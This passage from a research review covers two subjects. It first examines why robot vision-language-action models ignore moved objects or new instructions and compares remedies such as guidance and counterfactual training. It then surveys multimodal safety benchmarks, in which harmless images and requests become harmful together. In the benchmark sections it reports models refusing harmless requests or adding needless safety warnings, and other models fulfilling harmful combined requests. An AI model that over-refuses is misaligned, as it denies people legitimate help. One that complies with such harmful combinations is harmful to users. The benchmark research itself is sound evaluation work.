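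Exaggerating the difference between the instructed and uninstructed movements also exaggerates any error in it. With ω = 3, the formula gives three times the instructed movement minus twice the uninstructed one, so a 1 mm error in the instructed movement becomes 3 mm. *CofactVLA* (2026) argues that CAG's direct subtraction amplifies noise and can produce movements unlike any in training.

An independent test suggests that CAG does reduce performance on familiar tasks. Zhang and colleagues ran the version without a second model on π0.5 and confirmed the benefit: success on three of the LIBERO-CF suites rose from 12.3% to 17.9%. But success on the standard LIBERO tasks fell from 96.7% to 87.7%. Fang and colleagues had reported, based on tests with their physical robot, that CAG preserved performance on familiar tasks.

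Guidance can do even more harm when the scene does not suggest one particular task, because CAG needs a dominant learned behavior to subtract. Guo and colleagues trained π0.5 on 16 tasks that shared a scene and applied the same kind of guidance. At a strength of 1.5, completion fell from 89.4% to 25.0% on the training tasks and from 25.7% to 20.6% on tasks with recombined instructions. They argue that without an instruction the model can only guess among many tasks, so the difference between its predictions with and without the instruction is mostly noise.

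In *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models*, Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026) developed a method that uses the same subtraction and tested it on new combinations of familiar objects. Average success was 48.0% with the subtraction and 49.7% without it. They report that the method made models much more robust to damaged instructions, raising π0.5's success with a blank instruction from 50.1% to 70.5%. But a robot that succeeds more often with a blank instruction is getting more of the task from the scene, which is the shortcut that Fang and colleagues want to remove. The subtraction also cannot explain the rise, because the two predictions are the same when the instruction is blank.

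A few extra demonstrations can help as much as guidance. Fang and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations for four under-practised tasks on the physical robot and ran ten trials of each task. The totals out of 40 were:

| Demonstrations per new task | Successes without CAG | Successes with CAG |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 8 |
| 1 | 8 | 20 |
| 2 | 22 | 30 |

### Changing the training instead

LangForce, the method from Lian and colleagues, tries to prevent the shortcut during training. It adds 64 learned tokens to the vision-language model, and only the vectors for these tokens reach the part that generates movements. Each token can draw only on earlier ones, so the order of the input controls what the added tokens contain:

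1. In one pass, they come after the image but before the instruction. They can use only the image, and the movement generator learns what people usually do in that scene.
2. In another pass, they come after both the image and the instruction. The generator learns the movement for that particular instruction.
3. An extra term rewards the model if the added tokens from the image-only pass make the instruction easier to predict than the image does by itself.

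After training, the robot uses only the pass that includes the instruction, so LangForce does not slow it down.

The extra term is meant to make actions carry information about the instruction that the scene does not provide, but as implemented it cannot quite do that. The added tokens in the image-only pass depend only on the image, so they cannot contain anything about the instruction that the image lacks. The results are therefore better evidence that the method works than that the theory behind it is right.

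On SimplerEnv, a simulated test for models trained on recordings of real robots, LangForce raised average success from 55.2% to 66.5%. Without the extra term it reached 61.3%, so more than half of the gain came from the rest of the design. On LIBERO-Goal, LangForce raised success from 97.4% to 99.4%. A physical robot trained to handle four vegetables in the same scene succeeded in 80.8% of trials with LangForce, compared with 59.2% for the baseline. None of these tests pairs a scene from training with an instruction the model never saw in that scene.

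Guo and colleagues tested LangForce on recombined instructions in the scene with 16 tasks. It completed 14.1% of the tasks, compared with 17.2% for its baseline. LangForce also did worse on the training tasks, completing 35.0% compared with the baseline's 65.6%. They conclude that LangForce strengthens the statistical link between instructions and movements without teaching the model what the parts of an instruction mean.

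Lian and colleagues consider better data the more fundamental solution and recommend collecting demonstrations in scenes where several tasks are possible. RoboFollow's training data follow this principle, with a scene entropy of 3.78 bits, and π0.5 learned to use the instructions. Across RoboFollow's four groups of scenes, it chose the right object or action 92% of the time on training tasks, and far less often when the instruction was empty. But when the layout stayed the same and the instruction combined familiar words in a new way, that rate fell to 38.5%.

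Using a vision-language model that understood the scenes better did not solve this either. Qwen3-VL-4B, a newer model, correctly answered 19 of 20 questions about one group of scenes, while the model inside π0.5 answered 3. Yet after the same training, a robot model built on Qwen3-VL-4B chose correctly 31.1% of the time on recombined instructions in those scenes, compared with 37.8% for π0.5. Ambiguous scenes can force a model to use the instruction, but the model may still learn each instruction as a label for one practised task.

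## Robots asked for an object that has been moved

A robot that has learned to respond to each instruction with one practised movement will go to where the named object stood in its demonstrations. The standard LIBERO tests don't detect this because they leave the object in the same place. Moving the object shows whether the robot is looking for it or returning to a familiar place.

### What LIBERO-PRO changes

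LIBERO's scenes barely differ between training and testing, so Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, *LIBERO-PRO*, with larger changes to the objects' appearance or positions, the wording of the instruction, the background or the task itself.

A robot can often handle a new colour or a paraphrased instruction by repeating the movement it practised, but this doesn't work when the object's position or the task changes. In the LIBERO-Object suite, the position change swaps the requested object with another one in the scene, so the arrangement is new but the objects, positions and instruction are familiar. The task change keeps the scene the same and asks for a different object in it.

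Models that scored above 90% on LIBERO fell close to zero on many of these tests. π0.5 did best, succeeding 38% of the time on LIBERO-Goal after position changes, while OpenVLA and π0 scored 0%. In individual trials, a robot arm grasped at empty air after Zhou and colleagues removed the target, and made nearly the same movement when the instruction was random letters. They concluded that the models rely on rote memorisation.

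The benchmark's successor, *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), more cautiously argues that such failures do not by themselves show that memorisation is the cause. It also tested 17 models and found that the problem persists in newer ones. On the group of changes that includes moved objects, the best model, MolmoAct2, succeeded 63.8% of the time, compared with 97.2% in unchanged scenes.

"Memorisation" could mean that a robot has memorised what to do in a particular scene, or where to go for a particular instruction. These two problems call for different remedies.

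### Three places the arm could go

Zhang and colleagues used both changes together to find out what guides the arm. They tested six models on five LIBERO-Object tasks and recorded where the gripper first closed. They counted a trial as a reach if the gripper first closed on the requested object.

An object's usual place is where it stood in the demonstrations of its own task, but it can stand elsewhere when it is only background for another task. For the task change, the team chose scenes where the requested object's current position, its usual place and the position of the scene's original target were all different. They gave the robot the exact training instruction for the requested object.

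| What guides the arm | Object moved, same instruction | Same scene, new instruction |
|---|---|---|
| The scene | The object's usual place | The place of the scene's original target |
| A place remembered from the instruction | The object's usual place | The requested object's usual place |
| The object in the image | The moved object | The requested object |

The new instruction distinguishes a robot that follows the scene from one that remembers a place for each instruction. Moving the object cannot, because both robots go to the same spot. The results below are percentages of 200 trials per test, except for OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA, which had 100 trials per test. π0-FAST is a version of π0 that generates movements one token at a time.

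| Model | Moved: reached object | Moved: went to usual place | New instruction: went to scene's original target | New instruction: went to requested object's usual place | New instruction: reached object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| TurboVLA | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 0% | 100% | 83.5% | 15% | 0% |
| π0-FAST | 0% | 99.5% | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0% |
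| π0 | 0% | 98.5% | 0% | 98.5% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 21% | 60.5% | 18% | 78.5% | 1% |

OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and usually SmolVLA took the scene shortcut. The three π models mostly took the instruction shortcut, going to a memorized place instead of to the object in the image. Only π0.5 reached the moved object, in 42 of 200 trials. In 14 of those, the object had been moved to the usual place for other tasks, so the arm might have been repeating a learned movement.

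In LIBERO-Object, the requested object has only two usual places, so a model can learn the instruction shortcut by sorting ten instructions into two groups. Demonstrations with more varied object positions would make this shortcut harder to learn.

Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, found a similar pattern with a different method. They watched 381 trials of π0.5 with altered scenes or instructions. The model repeated the original task in 52% of trials and performed another practised task in 15%. In a few trials it mixed parts of practised tasks, and in only 4% did it fail to move coherently.

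In nine trials, the team swapped two objects and also shifted them slightly. Each time, the arm adjusted to the shift but tracked the wrong object, the one now near the requested object's usual place. The arm was therefore using vision to guide its movement rather than simply replaying fixed coordinates, but vision did not determine which object it moved toward.

### Attention to the moved object

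π0.5's occasional successes raise the question of whether it knows where the object is in the other trials too. Zhang and colleagues first looked at attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on every other token. They measured how strongly the tokens for an object's name drew on the part of the image that showed the object.

In π0.5, attention from the object's name to the image moved with the object. When the team moved a wine bottle, the share of this attention on the bottle's new position rose from 0% to 30%. Across nine moved objects, π0.5 gave the object 6.4 times as much attention as an average image patch when the instruction named it, and 1.3 times as much when the instruction named something else. In the four other models measured, even the named object received 0.8 to 1.5 times as much attention as an average patch.

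The three π models all build on the same vision-language model, PaliGemma, whose attention also moves with the object. After general robot training, π0.5's attention still moved with the object, but that of π0 and π0-FAST no longer did. This difference was present before the models were fine-tuned on LIBERO, so that fine-tuning did not cause it.

Attention is weak evidence of what information a model holds or how it behaves. It shows which tokens the model draws on, but not how that information affects the robot's movement, and averaging over all layers can hide a few that matter. For example, π0-FAST's attention barely favoured the named object, yet the model reached 80% of LIBERO-Goal objects that had moved less than 20 cm.

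### Blocking one route at a time

A causal test requires changing something inside the model and observing how the arm moves. In π0.5, an instruction can affect the movement in two ways. The image tokens attend to the instruction, which can make the named object stand out, and the action tokens that produce the movement then attend to the image tokens. The action tokens can also attend to the instruction directly.

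Zhang and colleagues blocked these routes by setting the relevant attention weights to zero in every layer, without changing the image or the instruction:

1. They stopped the image tokens from reading the instruction. If π0.5 was making no use of the object's location, the number of reaches should stay the same.
2. They stopped the action tokens from reading the instruction directly. If this route was pulling the arm to the usual place, reaches should increase.
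3. They blocked both routes, to see whether any additional reaches depended on the image.
4. They repeated the test in unchanged scenes, to see whether blocking a route simply damaged the model.

The table shows the results for 200 trials with moved objects. The count of reaches is strict because it leaves out the two tasks in which the object had moved to another task's usual place.

| Blocked route | Reached moved object | Went to its usual place | Completed task |
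|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Through the image | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

The count of completed tasks can exceed the count of strict reaches because it covers all five tasks. Across all five, the gripper closed first on the requested object in 43 trials with no route blocked, 6 with the image route blocked and 104 with the direct route blocked.

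π0.5 was therefore already using the object's location, since blocking the route through the image eliminated all 29 strict reaches. The direct route was working against it. Without that route, the arm reached the moved object more than twice as often and completed over five times as many tasks. Almost none of the additional reaches remained when the team blocked both routes, so they depended on the image.

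In unchanged scenes, π0.5 reached the object in 199 of 200 trials without the direct route and in all 200 with it, so it hardly needs this route for the tasks it was trained on. Training never penalised using the route, because the remembered place and the object's real position were the same in the demonstrations.

Blocking the image route impaired π0.5 somewhat even in unchanged scenes, where it reached the object in 213 of 250 trials. But that impairment is far too small to explain the fall from 29 to 0 when objects had been moved.

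This is much better evidence than the attention measurements that π0.5 had an ability that was being overridden. The team did not retrain π0.5 or tell it where the object was, so it could already find the object and carry out the task in many trials where it normally failed. The experiment also confirms that attention is a poor guide to behaviour, because blocking the direct route more than doubled the strict reaches but raised the action tokens' attention to the object by only about 4%.

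To test what the direct route carries, the team gave the action tokens the instruction for a different object while the image tokens still received the original one. In a task with orange juice, the arm went to the other object's usual place in 16 of 50 trials, compared with none when the action tokens received the original instruction. When the team also blocked the image route, the arm went there in all 50 trials. In a task with alphabet soup, the substituted instruction did not have this effect, and the arm reached the soup more often.

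Finding an object and remembering a place are not cleanly divided between the two routes. With both routes blocked, the instruction could not influence what the arm picked up, but the arm still went to the object's usual place in 86 of 200 trials, so the scene itself makes the arm more likely to go there. The instruction tokens also attend to the image before the action tokens attend to them, so the direct route can carry visual information too.

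The results do not extend to π0. Blocking either route produced no strict reaches. With the direct route blocked, π0 went to the usual place in 198 of 200 trials. With the image route blocked instead, it went to the suite's other usual place in 72 trials. So π0 seems to get the remembered place partly through the image tokens, and this test found no hidden ability to locate the object.

### Why π0.5 looked different on LIBERO-CF

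On LIBERO-CF, π0.5 completed the scene's original task in 60.9% of trials. Here, when given a new instruction, it went to the scene's original target in 18% of trials. Much of the difference is probably due to the choice of instructions and scenes.

A model can take the instruction shortcut only if it has learned where to go for that instruction. Zhang and colleagues used instructions that π0.5 had practised, but instructions in LIBERO-CF often name an object that was only in the background during training or was absent from the fine-tuning data. The model has no practised destination for such an instruction, so the scene has more influence on what it does. π0.5 repeated the old task in 69.6% of trials in the suite with unseen objects, its highest rate in any suite.

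That cannot be the whole explanation, because the rate was almost as high (66.8%) in the suite that asks for a different object from the LIBERO-Object scenes. Some of these trials may be instruction shortcuts. If the scene's original target now stands in the requested object's usual place, an arm that goes to the remembered place will pick up that target. Fang and colleagues would count this as performing the old task, whereas Zhang and colleagues chose scenes where the original target is not in the requested object's usual place. Such overlaps should be common, because the suite has only two usual places.

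### Strengthening one route and weakening the other

Pathway-separated guidance (PSG), the remedy from Zhang and colleagues, uses the blocks while the robot is running. At each of the ten steps in which π0.5 refines random noise into a movement, it predicts a velocity v, the direction and amount by which to change the movement. PSG also predicts the velocity with each route blocked and calculates each route's effect:

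g = v − v_without image route

d = v − v_without direct route

It then strengthens the effect of the image route and weakens that of the direct route:

v_PSG = v + a · g − b · d

The team set a to 5 and b to 1. For the image route, PSG blocks only the main camera's access to the words that name objects. It leaves the opening and closing of the gripper unchanged.

Suppose the object's usual place is on the right and the object is now on the left. The normal velocity is 4 to the right. It would be 5 without the image route and 1 without the direct route, so g = −1 and d = 3. PSG gives

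4 + 5 · (−1) − 1 · 3 = −4

and the arm goes left. Counterfactual action guidance (CAG) exaggerates the effect of the whole instruction instead. If the two effects simply add up, the velocity without any instruction is 4 + 1 − 3 = 2. Guidance at a strength of 1.5 then gives

2 + 1.5 · (4 − 2) = 5

which sends the arm further towards the wrong place. (CAG applies this formula to the finished movement, but the problem is the same.)

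The table compares success rates for π0.5, using the version of CAG that needs no second model.

| Test | No guidance | CAG | PSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-PRO, moved objects, Object suite | 16.6% | 16.4% | 40.8% |
| LIBERO-PRO, moved objects, average of three suites | 31.7% | 29.6% | 44.7% |
| LIBERO-PRO, new tasks, average of three suites | 29.6% | 32.1% | 34.3% |
| LIBERO-CF, average of three suites | 12.3% | 17.9% | 18.2% |
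| Standard LIBERO | 96.7% | 87.7% | 95.2% |

PSG's advantage is largest when objects have moved, which is when its two effects should conflict most. PSG and CAG perform about equally on LIBERO-CF. CAG also does not always strengthen the wrong effect. It reduced reaches for the moved alphabet soup from 21 to 5 of 50, but raised them for the orange juice from 14 to 47.

The gain in the Object suite comes from five of the ten objects. For example, PSG reached the milk in 46 of 50 trials, while π0.5 alone never did. PSG reached each of four other objects at most once in 50 trials. One was the BBQ sauce, whose name did not draw π0.5's attention to the right object. PSG can only amplify a signal that the model already has, and on π0 it produced 6 reaches in 500 trials and no successes.

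Robots often reach the object but still fail the task. With PSG, the robot reached the orange juice in every trial but put it in the basket in only 14%. For LIBERO-Goal objects moved more than 30 cm, PSG raised the reach rate from 24% to 50%, but the success rate only from 6% to 13%.

The headline result is somewhat optimistic because the team chose a and b using some of the tasks and starting positions in the test. On trials that used none of those tasks or starting positions, success in the Object suite rose from 13.9% to 28.2%. Each prediction took about 0.25 seconds instead of 0.16. A fine-tuned model from Zhan and colleagues did slightly better with moved objects, averaging 46.1% across the three suites compared with PSG's 44.7%.

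### Training on instructions that do not match

Ordinary training on demonstrations shows a robot only correct examples. *CounterAlign* (Kondoh, Ota and colleagues, 2026) creates wrong examples from correct ones. For instance, pairing the recorded movement of a robot picking up the milk with the instruction "pick up the butter" gives an example of not following the instruction, without a new recording.

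The method works as follows:

1. It replaces either the instruction or the movement in a demonstration with one from elsewhere in the dataset. The replacement has to be moderately similar, because a very similar one might still be correct and a very different one would be too easy to reject.
2. It trains a network to distinguish matching examples from mismatched ones. When it has replaced both the instruction and the movement, the result could be right or wrong, so it treats the example as unlabelled.
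3. It trains a second network to distinguish the demonstrators' movements from the model's own.
4. It combines their outputs into a reward and uses offline reinforcement learning, which improves a model from recorded data without new attempts by the robot.

With D_match and D_expert for the probabilities that the two networks assign to a good example, the reward is

r = (1 − w) · log D_expert + w · log D_match

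where w sets how much matching the instruction counts. The robot model still learns its movements only from the original, correctly labelled demonstrations. The reward determines how much each part of a demonstration counts. The mismatched examples therefore never show the robot the right movement for a new arrangement.

The table shows π0.5's success on LIBERO-PRO, with 100 trials per result. The middle column gives results after the same kind of reinforcement learning, but without mismatched examples.

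| Test | Ordinary training | Reinforcement learning only | CounterAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object suite, moved objects | 19% | 49% | 51% |
| Object suite, new tasks | 10% | 22% | 26% |
| Goal suite, moved objects | 29% | 36% | 41% |
| Goal suite, new tasks | 17% | 29% | 46% |

For moved objects in the Object suite, nearly all of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. The mismatched examples added the last two points, which is well within the margin of error. They helped more clearly on new tasks in the Goal suite, where they account for 17 of the 29 points gained. This fits their purpose, which is to teach the robot which movements an instruction rules out, not where an object has gone.

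CounterAlign also beat ordinary training on four physical tasks. For example, it raised success at putting dishes in a rack from 60% to 85%. Those tests changed the objects' positions and angles but did not recombine instructions, and each task had only ten trials.

Chen and colleagues instead give the robot correct demonstrations of the arrangements missing from its training data. For LIBERO, they mirror or shift a recorded scene, adjust the movement to fit, replay it in simulation and keep the successful attempts. Each instruction then appears with scenes that require different movements, so the robot can't succeed by remembering one place. These demonstrations, combined with a training step that processes each original and its altered copy at the same time, raised π0.5's average success with swapped objects from 36% to 59%. For a physical arm, the team varied the layouts without increasing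 the total number of demonstrations. Success at positions absent from training rose from 3 to 35 of 40 trials.

The altered scene must also look different enough from the original for the model to select the correct movement. When the team mirrored LIBERO-Object scenes from front to back, the main landmarks stayed in similar parts of the image even though the correct movement had changed. Success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%. Mirroring from left to right or adding a shift avoided the problem.

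## Harmless images and harmless requests that are dangerous together

Compositional harm occurs when a model follows a request that is harmless on its own but dangerous when combined with an equally harmless image. One example comes from SIUO, the benchmark in *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2025). It pairs a photo of an open fire with a message from someone who is very cold and wants to know the warmest place to put their hands. The literal answer is "in the fire", so a safe model has to work out that the person could get burned and suggest something else, such as a blanket.

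Neither the image nor the request contains anything alarming, unlike an openly harmful request in an altered form. A model may have learned to refuse dangerous-looking words and pictures, and to help with questions about fires and about cold hands. If it judges the image and the request separately, it has no reason to refuse the combination.

### Safe and unsafe combinations

*HoliSafe* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) classifies image-request pairs by whether the image and the request are each safe alone and whether they are safe together. The table shows which of the five combinations SIUO and HoliSafe test. It also gives the attack success rates of two leading 2024 models on HoliSafe, meaning the share of harmful requests each model fulfills.

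| Image | Request | Together | In SIUO | In HoliSafe | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Harmful | No | Yes | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| Safe | Unsafe | Harmful | No | Yes | 15.0% | 8.3% |
| Unsafe | Safe | Harmful | No | Yes | 44.0% | 41.1% |
| Safe | Safe | Harmful | Yes | Yes | 46.5% | 28.8% |
| Safe | Safe | Harmless | No | Yes | does not apply | does not apply |

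GPT-4o and Claude complied far more often when the request looked harmless. Whether the image was safe mattered less, so their refusals seem to have depended mainly on the request's wording. GPT-4o refused 1.2% of the harmless pairs, and Claude refused none.

The rates depend on which model judges the answers. The table uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, including for its own answers, where its average attack success rate was 20.8%. With GPT-4o as the judge, Claude's rate was 40.0%. The judges ranked the models in nearly the same order, so comparisons between models are more reliable than the rates.

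### Building and scoring SIUO

SIUO has 269 cases in nine areas, including self-harm, dangerous behaviour, privacy and religion. Researchers wrote 167 of them by hand. They either thought of a hazard and looked for a photo to fit it, or started with an everyday photo and wrote a request that would make it dangerous. The photo could not show anything explicitly harmful, and the request could not contain violence or hate, or openly encourage a dangerous or illegal act.

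GPT-4o helped to write the other 102 cases. It produced 1,019 requests from 2,000 photos. An automatic check removed those that were unsafe as text, which left 964, and human reviewers kept 102 of these. Gemini 1.5 found these cases easier, answering 74.5% of them safely, compared with 52.1% of the handwritten ones. The main results therefore use the 167 handwritten cases. With so few cases, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 7.6 points.

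The benchmark reports a safe rate, the share of answers that are safe, and an effective rate, the share that are useful. A bare "I can't help with that" to someone who may be suicidal is safe but not effective.

In the first evaluation, with human judges, GPT-4V had the highest safe rate at 53.3%, compared with a median of 23.7% for the other models. GPT-4V often refused without offering useful advice. GPT-4o, scored automatically, was safe 50.9% of the time and effective 95.8% of the time, but only 46.7% of its answers were both.

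Automatic scoring adds some noise, so small differences between models on SIUO mean little. GPT-4V, as a judge, agreed with humans about safety 82.4% of the time. *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026) repeated the check with GPT-4o as the judge and found about 85% agreement, but an F1 score of only 69.9. An F1 that far below accuracy usually means the judge is worse at recognising the rarer verdict.

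### Scores for newer models

The newest SIUO scores are for open models. In *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) report safe rates of 53.3% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 45.5% for Qwen3-VL-32B. Gemma-3-12B scored 31.1% and Gemma-3-27B scored 40.1%, so a larger model was not always safer. These models date from 2025, and their scores are weak evidence of how the best models of late 2026 would score.

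*What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) tested more recent commercial models on a related benchmark, MSSBench, which contains 1,960 pairs split evenly between safe and unsafe scenes (*SafeRI*, 2026). The study used the benchmark's chat portion, in which each of 600 requests appears once with a safe photo and once with an unsafe one. The models had to label each situation as safe or unsafe, and the table shows how often they were right.

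| Model | Safe scenes | Unsafe scenes | Overall | Corrected subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.3% | 82.5% | 88.4% | 92.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 84.3% | 79.3% | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.5% | 75.8% | 79.2% | 79.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 61.2% | 78.8% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 92.5% | 64.2% | 78.3% | 84.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 84.8% | 63.5% | 74.2% | 71.0% |
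| GPT-6 Luna | 81.8% | 49.7% | 65.8% | 66.5% |
| Image-size rule | 93.0% | 71.7% | 82.3% | 50.0% |

The last row is a rule that calls a photo unsafe if its longest side is over 640 pixels. The rule works because the benchmark's safe photos came from one collection, while its unsafe ones came from the web and tended to be larger. Of the models, only Claude Opus 5.5 clearly beat the rule.

Barrios and Barrios therefore made a corrected subset of 88 requests whose two photos match in size. The size rule does no better than chance on this subset, while the models' scores change by at most six points. The models probably weren't using size, because padding every photo to the same dimensions barely affected the two best open models. But a model trained on data with this flaw could learn to rely on size.

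All seven models missed dangers more often than they raised false alarms, even though their task was easier than ordinary use because they were told to judge safety. In another test, Barrios and Barrios gave two small open models 150 of the requests with no mention of safety. In one, the user asks for the best camera settings for photographing moving trains. The safe photo shows a rail yard from above, and the unsafe one shows what someone standing on the track would see. Given the unsafe photo, both models explained shutter speeds without mentioning the track.

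Across the 150 requests, Qwen3.5-2B warned of some risk for 55% of the unsafe photos and 45% of the safe ones. LFM2.5-VL-3B did so for about a quarter of each. Yet when prompted for a safety judgement, both models rated the unsafe photo as riskier in at least 92% of the same pairs. Like π0.5 with its moved objects, they often did not use information they had that would have improved their responses. The open models in this study all had under 10 billion parameters, and larger ones may warn users more reliably.

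### When the question gives away the danger

Many multimodal safety tests state the danger in the request as well as showing it in the image. A model can then refuse without looking at the image at all. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *VLSBench*, call this visual safety information leakage. With J for a safety judge, T for the text and V for the image, a harmful pair leaks if

J(T, V) = J(T)

so that the judge reaches the same verdict without the image. The team checked four benchmarks, using a safety classifier as the judge. The classifier called between 31% and 91% of the pairs harmful. In each benchmark, fewer than 1% of the pairs were harmful with the image but not without it.

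Safety training without images looks sufficient on benchmarks whose text requests reveal the danger. Hu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B to refuse harmful requests using only text. Its safety rate rose from 50.6% to 96.4% on one such benchmark and from 25.3% to 99.6% on another. The best method that trained on both images and text did less than one point better. On VLSBench, which has 2,241 image-request pairs whose requests do not reveal the danger, text-only training fell behind training on both.

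Results from Lee and colleagues show that a safety test can be very misleading when its requests reveal the danger on their own. SPA-VL, a safety-trained version of LLaVA, gave no unsafe answers on a benchmark where the requests themselves were unsafe, but it answered safely only 27.0% of the time on VLSBench and 43.7% of the time on SIUO.

HoliSafe has some leakage too. Barrios and Barrios gave 14 open models its requests without the images and had them rate the risk. The best model rated a random unsafe case riskier than a random safe one 91% of the time, and the median was 83%. Guessing would give 50%. Half of the models did better without the image than with it. Some of this may be by design, since HoliSafe also includes openly harmful requests, but a high score on HoliSafe is weak evidence that a model is combining image and text. The chat portion of MSSBench avoids the problem by using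 the same request for both photos.

### When refusing raises the score

SIUO contains only harmful pairs, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect safe rate. The effective rate would penalize its unhelpful refusals, but neither score measures how often a model refuses harmless requests. On a test split evenly between safe and unsafe scenes, a model that refused everything would score only 50%.

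*CSR-Bench* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error in 16 models. One part of the benchmark has 1,087 image-request pairs designed to be dangerous only in combination. Another has 296 harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as a question about violence in a video game. GPT-5-Nano scored the answers. The table shows results for five of the models.

| Model | Harmful pairs handled safely | Harmless pairs answered normally |
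|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70.3% | 63.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 93.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, reasoning version | 58.9% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.9% | 84.5% |
| Ovis2.5-9B | 36.2% | 90.0% |

Qwen3-VL-8B was the safest of the 16 models, but it also refused the most harmless requests. Ovis2.5-9B rarely refused any request, harmful or harmless. Gemini 3 Pro was almost as safe as Qwen3-VL-8B, and its answer rate on harmless requests was 30 percentage points higher, so a model can reach nearly the same level of safety while refusing far fewer harmless requests.

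A model may refuse too often because it can't tell safe situations from dangerous ones, or because it can but uses the wrong threshold for danger. Barrios and Barrios separate these problems by looking at the probability a model gives to the label "unsafe". For the train photos, Qwen3.5-2B gave 8.5% to the rail yard and 26.9% to the track. It ranked them correctly but called both scenes safe, because both figures are below 50%. Across the 600 requests, it rated the unsafe photo as riskier 88.0% of the time but labelled both photos correctly only 40.0% of the time.

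Using the best possible cutoff between safe and dangerous scores would raise Qwen3.5-2B's accuracy from 69.8% to 79.0%, but finding it requires already knowing the correct answers. Using a batch's average score as the cutoff doesn't require them and gives 76.9%. However, this relies on about half of the cases being dangerous. With LFM2.5-VL-3B, accuracy fell from 78.7% to 72.8% when only one case in ten was dangerous, which is probably still far more than in ordinary use. When every case was dangerous, the method caught only 61% of them.

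A refusal rate also does not measure milder forms of excessive caution, since a model that never refuses could still add safety warnings to every answer about cooking knives. *When Helpers Become Hazards* sorts responses to harmless questions into refusals, answers with needless safety warnings, and plain helpful answers.

### The same situation in words

To find out how much of the difficulty comes from the image, Liu and colleagues had Gemini rewrite each image and request as a single sentence with the same meaning. They then compared the scores:

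Δ = S(image and request) − S(text-only rewrite)

S is the share of correct responses, so a negative Δ means the model did worse with the image. For example, Ovis2.5-9B handled 36.2% of the harmful pairs safely and had a Δ of −13.8 points, which implies 50.0% for the text versions.

Of the 13 models with published gaps, 12 were less safe with the image. The exception, MiniCPM-4.5, was 4.7 points safer. All 13 refused more harmless requests with the image. A third set of questions asked the models to judge people's character or suitability from their appearance, which the models should decline to do. On these questions, ten models did worse with the image, by up to 34.3 points, and three did better, by up to 12.4 points.

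At least one of the published figures for LLaVA-1.5-7B must be wrong. Its reported rate of answering harmless pairs normally is 84.1%, and its reported Δ of −19.6 would put its text-only score at 103.7%. The overall pattern does not depend on this model.

Images are only part of the problem, because the models often missed a danger even when a sentence described the whole situation. Adding the gaps back to the scores shows that the models handled 40% to 71% of the harmful cases safely when the cases were presented as text.

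The gap also combines two possible failures, misinterpreting the image and failing to connect it with the request, because the rewritten sentence does both steps for the model. Because Δ compares averages, it can also be near zero when a model responds differently to the two versions. Qwen3-VL-8B's gap on harmful pairs was only −0.2 points, but the rewriting could have made its responses safer on some pairs and less safe on others.

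### Training on the missing combinations

If safety training has left out some combinations of image and request, one remedy is to add them. Lee and colleagues trained several models on 10,215 examples covering all five combinations and about 10,000 ordinary instruction examples. They also added a small classifier that labels the type of harm in the image.

On SIUO, this raised the safe rate of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 21.6% to 60.5%. Two earlier safety datasets that cover fewer combinations raised it to about 43%. Because SIUO's photos are harmless, an image classifier should find little in them, so most of the improvement probably comes from the examples.

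The improvement was much larger on HoliSafe's own test. For pairs of a safe image and a safe request that are harmful together, the attack success rate fell from 91.2% to 12.1%. GPT-4o wrote the requests for both the training and the test examples, so the model may have learned to recognise their style. On SIUO, which comes from a different source, about 40% of the answers were still unsafe.

The ordinary examples help to limit over-refusal, but they also make the model comply with more harmful requests. Without them, the trained model complied with 10.4% of HoliSafe's harmful requests and refused 1.0% of the harmless ones. With 15,000 ordinary examples, it complied with 19.2% of the harmful requests and refused 0.1% of the harmless ones.

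Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026), in *Compositional Unalignment*, got a large improvement from far fewer examples. They had Qwen3-VL-32B write two requests for each of 700 everyday photos, one harmless and one that became harmful only with that photo. The right response was a helpful answer to the first and a refusal of the second. Because each photo appears with both responses, the model can't learn to refuse certain photos, but it could still learn to choose its response from the wording of the request alone.

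Fine-tuning on these 1,400 examples raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's safe rate on SIUO from 26.3% to 69.5%, but also raised over-refusal on a separate set of harmless requests from 0.2% to 7.0%. Pragma-VL, a much longer training pipeline that uses about 123,000 annotated examples and reinforcement learning, reached 61.1% on SIUO with 42.3% over-refusal. The 8-point difference in safety is within the margin of error for 167 cases, but the difference in over-refusal is too large to be chance. Lee, Shu and Xiong warn that scores like these measure how a model behaves on the test, not how robust its safety is.

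Their SIUO scores are not directly comparable with those from the HoliSafe study, because LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 13.2% in one study and 21.6% in the other before any safety training.

### Transferring safety awareness

Xiao and colleagues try to make better use of the safety behaviour a model already has. In a pilot test, Qwen3-VL-8B responded safely 98.3% of the time when the text stated the danger, but 53.3% of the time when the danger depended on the image. The 98.3% score is much higher than the model's text-only score on CSR-Bench, probably because CSR-Bench's text-only rewrites often leave the danger implicit.

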